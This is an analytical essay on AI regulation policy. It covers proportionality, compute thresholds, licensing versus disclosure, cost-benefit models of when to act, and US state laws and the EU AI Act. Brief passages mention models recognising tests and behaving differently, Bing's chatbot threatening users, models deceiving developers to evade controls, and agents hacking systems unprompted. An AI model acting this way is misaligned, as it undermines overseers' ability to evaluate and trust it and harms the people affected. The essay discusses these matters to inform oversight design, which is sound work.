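# Calibrating AI Regulation: Proportionality, Licensing Thresholds and Regulatory Capture

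## What AI regulators are trying to balance

AI regulation is the set of laws, agency rules and agreements through which governments try to limit harm from artificial intelligence. One branch covers the most capable general-purpose systems, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and its rivals, and the few companies able to build them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that all the US bills cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that an AI system commits with little human control. Most also cover the loss of human control over the system itself. These systems may also speed up work in medicine, agriculture and clean technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, advised California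 to weigh those benefits against the material risks.

### Two kinds of error

Regulators can act too early or too late, and can demand too much or too little. The British government worried mainly about acting too early when it wrote, in a March 2023 policy paper, that specific rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT would be "premature" and could stifle innovation. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how, by early 2024, the government had accepted that binding rules would probably come in time, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was pressing it to move faster. The think tank granted that hasty rules could slow innovation or soon go out of date, but argued that delay would leave existing harms unaddressed and let other countries set the terms. Delay could also hurt innovation, because businesses would not know what rules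 to plan for.

A premature or heavy rule burdens developers first, and small developers more than large ones. Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, while a startup cannot. His firm invests in startups and so has a financial interest in the argument, but a fixed compliance cost does take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If a rule costs every developer $2 million a year, that is 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 20% for one that earns $10 million. Customers also have fewer products to choose from, while the largest companies may come out ahead because they have lost a competitor.

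When a rule comes too late or is too weak, the people harmed are mostly outside the industry. A patient whose hospital loses its records in a cyberattack, for example, had no say in how the model used in the attack was tested. Bommasani and colleagues note that some of these harms may be irreversible, but that experts disagree about how likely they are. Victims of an attack are also easier to see than victims of an overly strict rule, because nobody can name the company that was never founded or the drug that came two years late. That probably pushes governments towards strict rules just after an incident and leaves them open to industry lobbying the rest of the time.

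When to regulate and how heavily are separate choices. A duty to publish test results can come early and impose little burden, while an emergency ban after a disaster comes late and imposes a heavy one. Much of the case for early disclosure rules is that they give the regulator evidence about whether anything stronger is necessary.

### The basic terms

A foundation model is an AI model that takes large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can serve many different purposes. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the most capable level of its time. In March 2025 Bommasani and colleagues listed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 as examples, but newer models have since overtaken both. A law that named the models it covered would therefore be out of date within months.

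Legislators therefore look for something they can measure, and many have chosen training compute, the total amount of calculation used to make a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOPS, with an S, usually means operations per second, a rate rather than a total, and policy papers, including CSIS's, sometimes use the wrong one.

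The European Union set its threshold for models that might pose "systemic risk" at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), and several American laws use 10^26. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak rate of a high-end AI chip of the early 2020s, would need more than 300 years to reach the European threshold. Ten thousand such chips at full speed would reach it in about twelve days, and 10^26 in about four months. A compute threshold therefore picks out developers with access to very large data centres, but it does not measure danger directly. Its advantage is that a company can estimate the figure before training begins, whereas it can test what a model is able to do only once the model exists.

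Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and sells access.

A licence is government permission that a company must get before it trains, releases or operates a model. A duty to notify or publish is milder, because the company may go ahead once it has done so. An incumbent is a company already established in the market. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is steered towards the interests of the industry, or of some firms in it, and away from the public's. Capture can lead to either kind of error, because incumbents may lobby for tests that only they can afford, or the whole industry may lobby for no tests.

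### Proportionality

Courts and regulators already have a method, called proportionality, for weighing a rule's burden against its purpose. German judges have applied it in three steps since a 1958 case about pharmacies, and *Proportionality*, a glossary entry by ACA-Europe, an association of European administrative courts, sets out the same steps. First, the measure must be suited to its aim. Second, there must be no less restrictive measure available that would achieve it. Third, the benefit of achieving the aim must exceed the harm the measure causes.

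Two UK Supreme Court judges, Reed and Toulson (2015), in *R (on the application of Lumsdon and others) v Legal Services Board*, reviewed how the EU's Court of Justice applies the proportionality test. The case concerned a scheme that required criminal advocates to pass an assessment by judges. They found that most of the argument in practice is about milder alternatives, and that the EU court usually leaves out the final weighing unless one of the parties raises it. In one of their examples, Spain required people to get permission before taking large sums of cash out of the country. The EU court ruled that Spain could require only a declaration in advance, because this would let the authorities supervise just as effectively without holding up the transaction. In a German case about milk powder, the court rejected the inspection of every consignment because random checks would have been enough.

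The test gives lawmakers considerable discretion. A government need not disprove every conceivable alternative, and it may choose a higher level of protection than its neighbours. When the EU's own legislature makes a complex economic or social choice, the court generally intervenes only if the measure is "manifestly inappropriate". Lawmakers can also act as a precaution before anyone is hurt, while the size of a risk is still uncertain, provided that the assessment does not rest on purely hypothetical considerations. Reed and Toulson add that when the evidence is limited, a planned review in the light of experience may help justify a rule.

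Governments must meet these requirements under EU law. British law also requires the Legal Services Board, the regulator in the case, to have regard to the principle that regulation should be proportionate. American courts apply no general test of this kind to economic regulation, so the three questions can guide US legislators in drafting a law, but a company could seldom use them to overturn it.

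A simple rule might bar companies from releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP until a government agency has tested it and approved the release. The aim would be to prevent the general release of models that could help someone carry out a major cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

The rule suits that aim if the agency's tests can detect the dangerous abilities and the models that have them are above the compute threshold. If developers learn to produce the same abilities with 10^24 FLOP, the rule would burden large models and miss the dangerous small ones.

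A milder rule might work as well as the licence. It could require the company to send the agency its test results thirty days before release, and let the agency order a halt. The release would then go ahead if the agency did nothing, whereas under the licence it would be blocked. The Court of Justice has accepted prior permission only where a later check would come too late to be effective, which here depends on the kind of release. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can withdraw it the same day, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. The permission requirement is therefore easier to defend for open weights than for closed ones, though even for open weights its defenders would have to explain why thirty days' notice is too little.

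The burden on the developer includes $18 million in sales lost during the wait and the $2 million of compliance costs from the earlier example, for a total of $20 million per model. US bills commonly define a catastrophe as more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 to 100 deaths. Counting only money, the rule is justified if it lowers the chance of a $1 billion loss by at least 2 percentage points for each model it covers. Counting lives would make the rule easier to justify, and counting the users who have to wait would make it harder. A reduction of 2 percentage points is large for an ordinary product and perhaps small for a model that can break into a power grid on its own. Nobody has measured how much the rule would lower the risk, so people who agree about everything else in this example can still disagree about the rule.

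### From 2023 to the new Congress

In 2023 OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a state bill that would have placed duties on developers, computing providers and auditors and required a way to shut a model down completely. Federal policy turned to deregulation in 2025 under President Donald Trump, although the Senate rejected a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, according to Mintz's *2026 AI Policy And Semiconductor Outlook* (2026). California and New York in 2025, and Illinois in 2026, enacted laws requiring large developers to publish their plans for managing severe risks. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House considered a compulsory review of new models but settled on a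 voluntary one in June. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress convenes in January 2027, but most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that these requirements will stop many of them.

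### The camps

Supporters of licensing think that penalties imposed after harm occurs come too late. In October 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, published an outline under which every AI company would need a federal charter to do business, much as a national bank does. Her office argues in a press release by Swenson (2026), *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*, that harms from AI can spread too fast for later enforcement to stop them and that fines do not repair the damage. The plan would also separate AI companies from the big technology platforms and put union and public-interest seats on their boards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, backs the plan.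 She points out in Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators already have to meet public terms before they open for business. Jayapal intends the charter to end the dominance of the largest firms, but whether it would do so depends a good deal on how much a charter would cost a small company.

A larger group would let companies release models without permission but require them to publish information about their safety practices. Under this approach, which Bommasani and colleagues call "trust but verify", outside experts check that information and the law protects employees who report problems. A draft bill of June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, shows how this might look in federal law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress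 With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would publish a safety plan and admit independent auditors every six months, and these duties would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. The obvious weakness is that a company can disclose a risk in full and release the model anyway. Audits also have less support than disclosure. Legislators in California and New York removed mandatory outside checks from their bills before passing them, while Illinois legislators kept theirs.

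Perault is among those who would regulate only what people do with AI. He argues that if someone hurts another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't restrict making hammers. Fraud and civil rights violations are already illegal whatever the tool, so he would spend public money on training prosecutors. The British government took a similar approach in 2023. This works well when the authorities can find the culprit and a court can remedy the damage, but less well for a biological attack or an AI agent that breaks into a system without being told to. Bills already before Congress would make developers as well as operators liable for hacking by AI agents (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

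Developers and users of open-weight models have the narrower concern that they may be unable to comply with rules written for closed models. In July 2026 a group of technology companies published an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open models, and Microsoft has since counted more than 270 signatories. In the letter, which IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026) reprints, they argue that open weights let startups and universities build without training a model from scratch and let outsiders look for flaws. They also concede that a developer loses control of the weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

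All of these positions involve commercial interests. Nvidia, which sells more chips when there are many small AI developers, signed the letter. Anthropic did not sign, and the remedies its chief executive prefers, such as mandatory safety testing, would favour "whoever already owns the compute", as the Hindustan Times editorial *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* puts it. OpenAI signed, though it had called for licensing in 2023.

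## Deciding whether to act now or wait

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a difficulty in controlling most new technologies. While a technology is young, a government can change its course easily, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what needs changing. Once the effects are obvious, businesses and households depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Policy writers call this Collingridge's dilemma.

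*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a related "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. A government may entrench a measure that does not work if it acts early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits for conclusive data.

In Collingridge's account, a technology's effects eventually become clear, but AI's may not, because developers replace each model before researchers have finished studying it. Bengio and colleagues published their survey in February 2026, using evidence published before December 2025. Anthropic's Mythos brought a sudden jump in capability two months later, in April. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so some of the evidence is getting harder to collect.

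Laws can be as hard to change as technologies. Bommasani and colleagues point to the early internet, where the first design and governance choices shaped what was possible for decades. A clumsy early rule could therefore outlast the conditions that produced it.

Waiting can also last for years. In Britain, a House of Commons committee concluded in October 2016 that AI should be studied further before it was regulated, and a House of Lords committee found existing rules sufficient in 2018. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of the most powerful models but had not done so by mid-2025, according to Ritchie and colleagues. Britain did use the time to set up an institute that tests advanced models. Still, a decision to wait is easier to defend if the government says at the start which finding would lead it to act.

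### When a rule pays for itself

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much evidence a government needs before it acts. Suppose a legislature could wait two years for better information, and a preventable AI disaster in that time would cost $50 billion. A disclosure rule would cost $0.2 billion over the two years and cut the probability of the disaster by a quarter, perhaps because companies that must publish their tests run better ones. A licensing requirement would cost $5 billion and halve the probability.

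A rule's expected benefit exceeds its cost when p × r × H is greater than C, where p is the probability of the disaster without the rule, r is the share of that probability the rule removes, H is the cost of the disaster and C is the cost of the rule. The break-even probability is therefore C / (r × H). This is 0.2 / (0.25 × 50), or 1.6%, for disclosure and 5 / (0.5 × 50), or 20%, for the licence.

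Even if the chance of disaster were 20%, the licence would only be as good as doing nothing, and disclosure would still be the better choice. Moving from disclosure to the licence costs another $4.8 billion and removes another quarter of the probability of disaster, which is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster exceeds 38.4%.

Suppose the disclosure rule has a 25% chance of demanding the wrong tests, and undoing it would cost $0.4 billion. That adds $0.1 billion to the expected cost and raises the break-even from 1.6% to 2.4%, which is still low. If undoing the rule cost $10 billion instead, the break-even would be 21.6%. The rule would prevent just as much harm as before, but the legislature would need far stronger evidence before passing it. Legislators can therefore act early when a rule is cheap to undo, but should wait longer as that cost rises. They have some control over the cost,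 for instance through a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless they renew it.

Nobody knows p, the chance of disaster. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that there is no past data with which to calibrate estimates of the risk from human-level AI. This is a serious problem for the licence, since nobody can show that p is 40% rather than 10%. It matters less for disclosure, where the legislature only has to judge whether p is above 2.4%. But r, the share of p that a measure removes, is no better known. If disclosure removed only a fortieth of p, its break-even would be 24%, and it would look no better than the licence.

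### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

The calculation above treats the decision as a single choice. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) studied how a society should act when it can learn about the risk over time. They imagine a planner who decides, sector by sector, whether to keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the sectors using it suffer damage, and some of them cannot switch back. In one of their examples, schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

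The planner learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. If μ is the planner's current probability that a disaster will happen at some point, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, then μ changes at the rate −λμ(1 − μ) while no disaster occurs. In the numerical example, μ starts at 20%, and the disaster, if there is one, arrives after 20 years on average. The probability then falls to about 13% after ten years without a disaster and 8% after twenty.

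In simplified form, the planner should switch a sector to the new technology when

Q_N − Q_O > μ × λ × η × L

The left side is the extra output the sector would gain now, where Q_N and Q_O are output under the new and old technologies. On the right, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back after a disaster, and L is everything it would then lose, compared with returning to the old technology. Early on, the right side is too large for most sectors. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology's output advantage grows, so the planner switches more sectors over, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

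Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that half the sectors could not switch back to the old technology and that damage would be one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Adoption should be slower in the second case because they assume damage grows with capability, so a faster-improving technology could do more harm to a sector that is stuck with it. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less by comparison. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), they assumed fixed damage instead, and faster improvement then justified faster adoption. They think growing damage fits AI better, which is plausible for cyberattacks but less obviously so for students who stop learning to write.

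The 40 years are not a forecast, because the true values of the model's inputs are, as Acemoglu and Lensman say, hugely uncertain. They got the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. Their model also works only if the new technology grows more slowly than the 4% rate at which they discount the future, which excludes very rapid AI-driven growth.

Private companies would adopt the technology faster than the planner would because they bear only part of the damage. The ideal remedy is a tax in each sector equal to the expected damage that companies ignore. If the government cannot set taxes so precisely, it can improve matters by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. This supports introducing AI in stages, but it supports a ban on training new models only if training itself causes irreversible harm.

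If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and so would the right side of the condition. The planner should then adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, goes further and questions whether anyone learns from waiting. In his model, regulators discover harm only when people use the technology.

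Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI brings $1 billion of benefit in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, $4 billion of damage in each. A planner who ignored learning would adopt it only if the chance of harm were below 25%. But full use in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful, and the planner can then stop. Leaving aside discounting, this makes adoption worthwhile up to a 40% chance of harm, where the expected loss of $0.6 billion in the first period equals the expected gain in the second. If adoption cannot be reversed, more caution is in order, and at a 25% chance of harm the best course in Gans's model would be to adopt at half scale and watch what happens.

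Whether waiting lets regulators learn about a harm before it happens depends on the kind of harm. Laboratories can test whether a model helps someone design a pathogen before anyone releases the model, but they can't test how ten years of chatbot use will affect schooling.

Acemoglu and Lensman also leave out other countries. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, lists rival nations with less reliable safety procedures among the reasons for going faster. If half of the risk in the $50 billion example came from foreign models the rules could not reach, each rule would prevent half as much harm. The break-even would double, to 3.2% for disclosure (before any cost of undoing it) and 40% for the licence. But rivals weaken the case for caution more in some areas than in others. A foreign model can attack a domestic power grid, whereas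 a country that keeps an unproven AI tutor out of its schools protects its own students whatever its rivals do.

### How much evidence is enough

In *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence about the risks. They feared that major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. Representative Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues made a similar argument about California's SB 1047, writing to Governor Newsom that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Newsom also called for an approach based on empirical evidence when he vetoed the bill.

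Casper and colleagues reply that such demands can turn into a reason for never acting. They recall a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to do nothing about tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They also report that five of the article's seventeen co-authors had ties to technology companies that it did not disclose. A note was later added to the article stating that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Those ties are a reason to read the argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

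Casper and colleagues argue more convincingly that some of the evidence legislators are waiting for will never exist unless the law requires companies to record it. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published what caused it, so outside researchers could learn little from the episode. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid keeping such records. The paper quotes standard advice that warns employees against describing dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may later show the document to a jury.

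Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to pass a process rule quickly. They list fifteen measures that would produce evidence, including a register of frontier models, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

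The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani and his co-authors set a high standard of evidence for highly committal policy, and a duty to report incidents commits a government to very little. The California report, on which Bommasani was a lead writer, later counted modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harm, and recommended policies that would generate more evidence.

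The main disagreement is about measures in the middle, such as risk assessment by an independent third party, which is one of the fifteen. Casper and colleagues say that the burdens are generally light and that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. That is more reassuring for OpenAI or Google than for a company with forty employees. A process rule like this also becomes a licensing requirement if a company may not release its model until the assessor has signed the report.

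### The case for waiting

In testimony for the congressional hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer (2025) defended America's "try-first" approach against what he called Europe's "regulate-first" approach. Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets. He argues that rules written in advance treat entrepreneurs as guilty of a theoretical future crime, and he blames such rules for the weakness of Europe's digital industry. In the 1990s, by contrast, Congress left the internet largely free of special regulation, and American companies came to lead almost every part of computing. Like Perault, he wants states to police harmful uses of AI under their existing laws.

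Early rules sometimes turn out badly. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but its legislators voted to delay it before it took effect. Thierer attributes the delay to the law's cost and confusing provisions. Investors and founders had to plan around the law in the meantime.

The internet is a weaker precedent. Europe and the United States differed in venture capital, language and market size as well as in regulation, so the comparison cannot show how much regulation mattered. The harms of the early web were also mostly small enough for courts to deal with one at a time. But a company may be unable to pay for a $50 billion disaster, in which case the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful.

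Thierer's position on disclosure is fairly mild. He wants Congress to override state rules on frontier models, but he says it could consider new federal transparency requirements or tailored liability rules, subject to strict cost-benefit analysis. Martin Casado, a partner at Perault's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, sets a stricter condition. Casper and colleagues quote him as saying that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. That condition is nearly circular when applied to disclosure, because developers hold much of the information that would reveal the marginal risk.

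### If-then commitments

People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. They can use an if-then commitment, a duty that a company or government accepts now but that takes effect only if AI gains a stated capability. For example, a law might require developers to restrict access to any model that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. People who think that ability is ten years away lose little by agreeing to the rule now, which would also be in place in time if the ability appeared next year, as others expect.

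Making the licence conditional on a test also lowers its expected cost. If a licence costs $5 billion but has only a 10% chance of coming into force during the waiting period, its expected cost is $0.5 billion. The full cost would arise only after a test had shown that the danger had grown.

Companies already make promises of this kind. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing the safeguards they plan to add as their models become more capable. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover, how they define thresholds and what happens when a model reaches one. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes commitments that call for safeguards when new evidence of risk appears from those that require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. The difference matters most when evidence is thin,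 because a lack of evidence delays release under the second kind of commitment.

A trigger is measurable if two competent testers who examined the same model would agree on whether it had been met. "Provides meaningful help with biological weapons" is not measurable, because the testers could agree on every fact and still disagree about the word "meaningful". A better trigger would compare two groups of novices on a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. One group would have the model and the other only an internet search engine, and the trigger would be met if the first group succeeded at least twice as often. Setting the threshold at "twice" is a political choice about how much risk to accept, which legislators would make before testing begins so that testers do not have to.

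The law must also specify how the test is run. Bengio and colleagues report that the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, vary with who the testers are, how many rounds of attacks they run and which tools the model can use. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could give the model few tools and little time. The rule should therefore state the number of attempts, the tools, the computing budget and whether testers may switch off the model's safeguards. Someone other than the developer should be able to repeat the test. The test must also happen early enough to be useful, which for a dangerous model may mean before the company's own staff start using it.

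Some test results will be unclear. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. A law that required proof of danger would not have covered those models. To cover them, it would have had to apply unless testers had ruled the danger out. Because a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, a reassuring score is weaker evidence than an alarming one. This is a reason to prefer the stricter wording where the harm would be irreversible. That wording will also catch some harmless models, so governments should be able to lift the resulting duty quickly.

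## Choosing how much to demand of developers

Short of requiring a licence, a legislature can make developers publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers or submit to independent audits, and it can give officials the power to order a shutdown. California's legislature started near the strict end of that range in 2024 and passed a much less demanding law a year later.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

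*The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) singles out three provisions of Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which caused a long fight. Developers would have been liable if their models caused or materially enabled "critical harms". They would also have had to build in a way to shut their models down completely, which worried supporters of open models because developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers. Cloud companies would have had to monitor their customers' AI development, which raised fears of surveillance and of business secrets reaching competitors.

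Governor Newsom raised a different objection in his veto message, which CSIS quotes. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then convened the working group behind the California report, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

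SB 53 dropped the liability, the shutdown switch and the monitoring by cloud companies. It kept the safety framework, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and it requires a transparency report with each new frontier model. Legislators added a requirement for outside audits in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, although the audits would not have started until 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

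The new law does little about the problem Newsom named. It still applies only to models trained with enormous computing power, and it reserves most of its duties for companies with large revenues. It differs from SB 1047 in placing a lighter burden on developers. A rule that misses dangerous small models is easier to defend if it is less burdensome, but the outcome suggests that SB 1047 failed more because of what it demanded than because of which models it covered.

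### What each duty can do

Suppose a company's tests show that its new model can break into a hospital's computer network. The company plans to release the model behind a filter meant to block hacking requests, but some of its engineers think the filter is weak.

The state would first see the company's safety framework. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) require this framework in almost the same words, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template that both share with California. A large developer must publish a plan explaining how it identifies models that could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it applies and how it decides on release. With each new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments,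 their results and the role of outside evaluators. The state would therefore learn roughly what the hacking tests had found, except for anything the company redacted to protect trade secrets or security.

The state could not stop the release, though it could fine the company for breaking its own framework. An early release would break the law if the company had promised to hold back any such model until outside testers had failed to defeat the filter, but not if it had promised only that senior managers would weigh the risks. Precise promises therefore carry more legal risk than vague ones. The company can also rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The ban on materially false statements may do more good here, since the company could not call the filter strong while its own tests showed otherwise.

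Now suppose that the company releases the model, a criminal gang uses it to shut down a hospital, and three patients die. In New York or Illinois the company would probably not have to report this. The statutes require companies to report harm from a "catastrophic risk", but reserve that term for incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A cyberattack counts only if the model also acts with no meaningful human oversight, and here the gang was in charge. Even the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it results in death or injury. Companies must report an event before anyone is hurt only if a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

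Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define an incident more broadly, as an event that caused or could have caused harm. A regulator would learn more from a register that included near misses, because they are usually more common than disasters. But it is hard to decide what counts as a near miss. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

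Whistleblower protection might reveal the weak filter before release. Illinois forbids developers from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. This is a small burden on the company, and it can produce information that no company would put in a public framework. But it works only if somebody decides to speak, and the act protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A salesperson who overheard the engineers would have to rely on other laws.

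Illinois became the first state to require audits of large AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Each year, a large developer must hire an outside auditor and show it all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and how good the developer's internal controls are.

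The auditor does not have to decide whether the model is safe, so a company with a vague framework could release the model with the weak filter and pass the audit. The audit may also come months after the release, and the state receives a redacted copy of the report.

A shutdown order could take the model away from the gang, but only if the weights had stayed on the company's servers. Officials would also have to know about the danger, so the power is of little use without good reporting. None of the three state laws gives officials this power or requires the shutdown switch proposed in SB 1047. CSIS reports that EU legislators never considered a compulsory shutdown power either. However, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

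Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes emergency orders that a court would promptly review (ARI, 2026). The review matters because officials can be wrong, and an order that takes a widely used model offline also cuts off the hospitals that rely on it.

### Independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation (IVO) would judge whether a developer's framework, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, which an Illinois auditor is not required to do. The government would license private bodies to do this work and set their qualifications. A developer would hire one of them and open its testing and security practices to inspection, and the IVO would repeat its assessment as the developer's models changed. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, describes this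 kind of arrangement in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill. According to CSIS, Virginia and Connecticut have recently enacted versions of this approach.

In the hospital example, an IVO could reject a framework that left everything to the managers' judgement. The law would determine whether that rejection stopped the release. If a company needs an IVO's approval before it may release a model, the IVO is in effect a private licensing office; otherwise it is an auditor with a harder question to answer.

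Somebody also has to define "acceptably low". ARI would have the government set binding standards of adequacy and, in the final phase of its plan, assign a verifier for each area of risk. If the verifiers set the standard and developers choose among them, a lenient verifier may attract the most business. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, instead proposed a single self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American broker-dealers.

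In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball argued for private verification in April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, still thinks a light touch should be the default, but he concluded from Mythos that leaving the industry alone was unlikely to work. He also rejects a licensing agency like the Food and Drug Administration, because he thinks the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one body to master and that such an agency would attract political pressure from both the industry and its opponents.

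Ball would start with a national transparency rule and more money for government testing of national-security risks. Private organisations would then check, through inspections much like audits, whether the largest developers' claims about their safeguards were true. He names three groups that already do related work: Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute.

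Several specialised bodies could probably cover more ground than one agency, and a company would find it harder to lobby all of them. But Ball's inspectors would check whether a company's claims were true, which helps only if the claims are demanding. A company that honestly said its filter stops half of all hacking attempts would pass. There may also be too few inspectors. Amuse on X imagines a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so the shortage has the effect of a ban.

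### How the laws compare

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties are broadly worded, so a Code of Practice spells out how to meet them. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the act either way.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
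|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate tier |
| Outside checks | Company discloses any it used | Company discloses any it used | Annual audit of compliance | Evaluation of the model, with exceptions |
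| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, mainly under a separate EU directive |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

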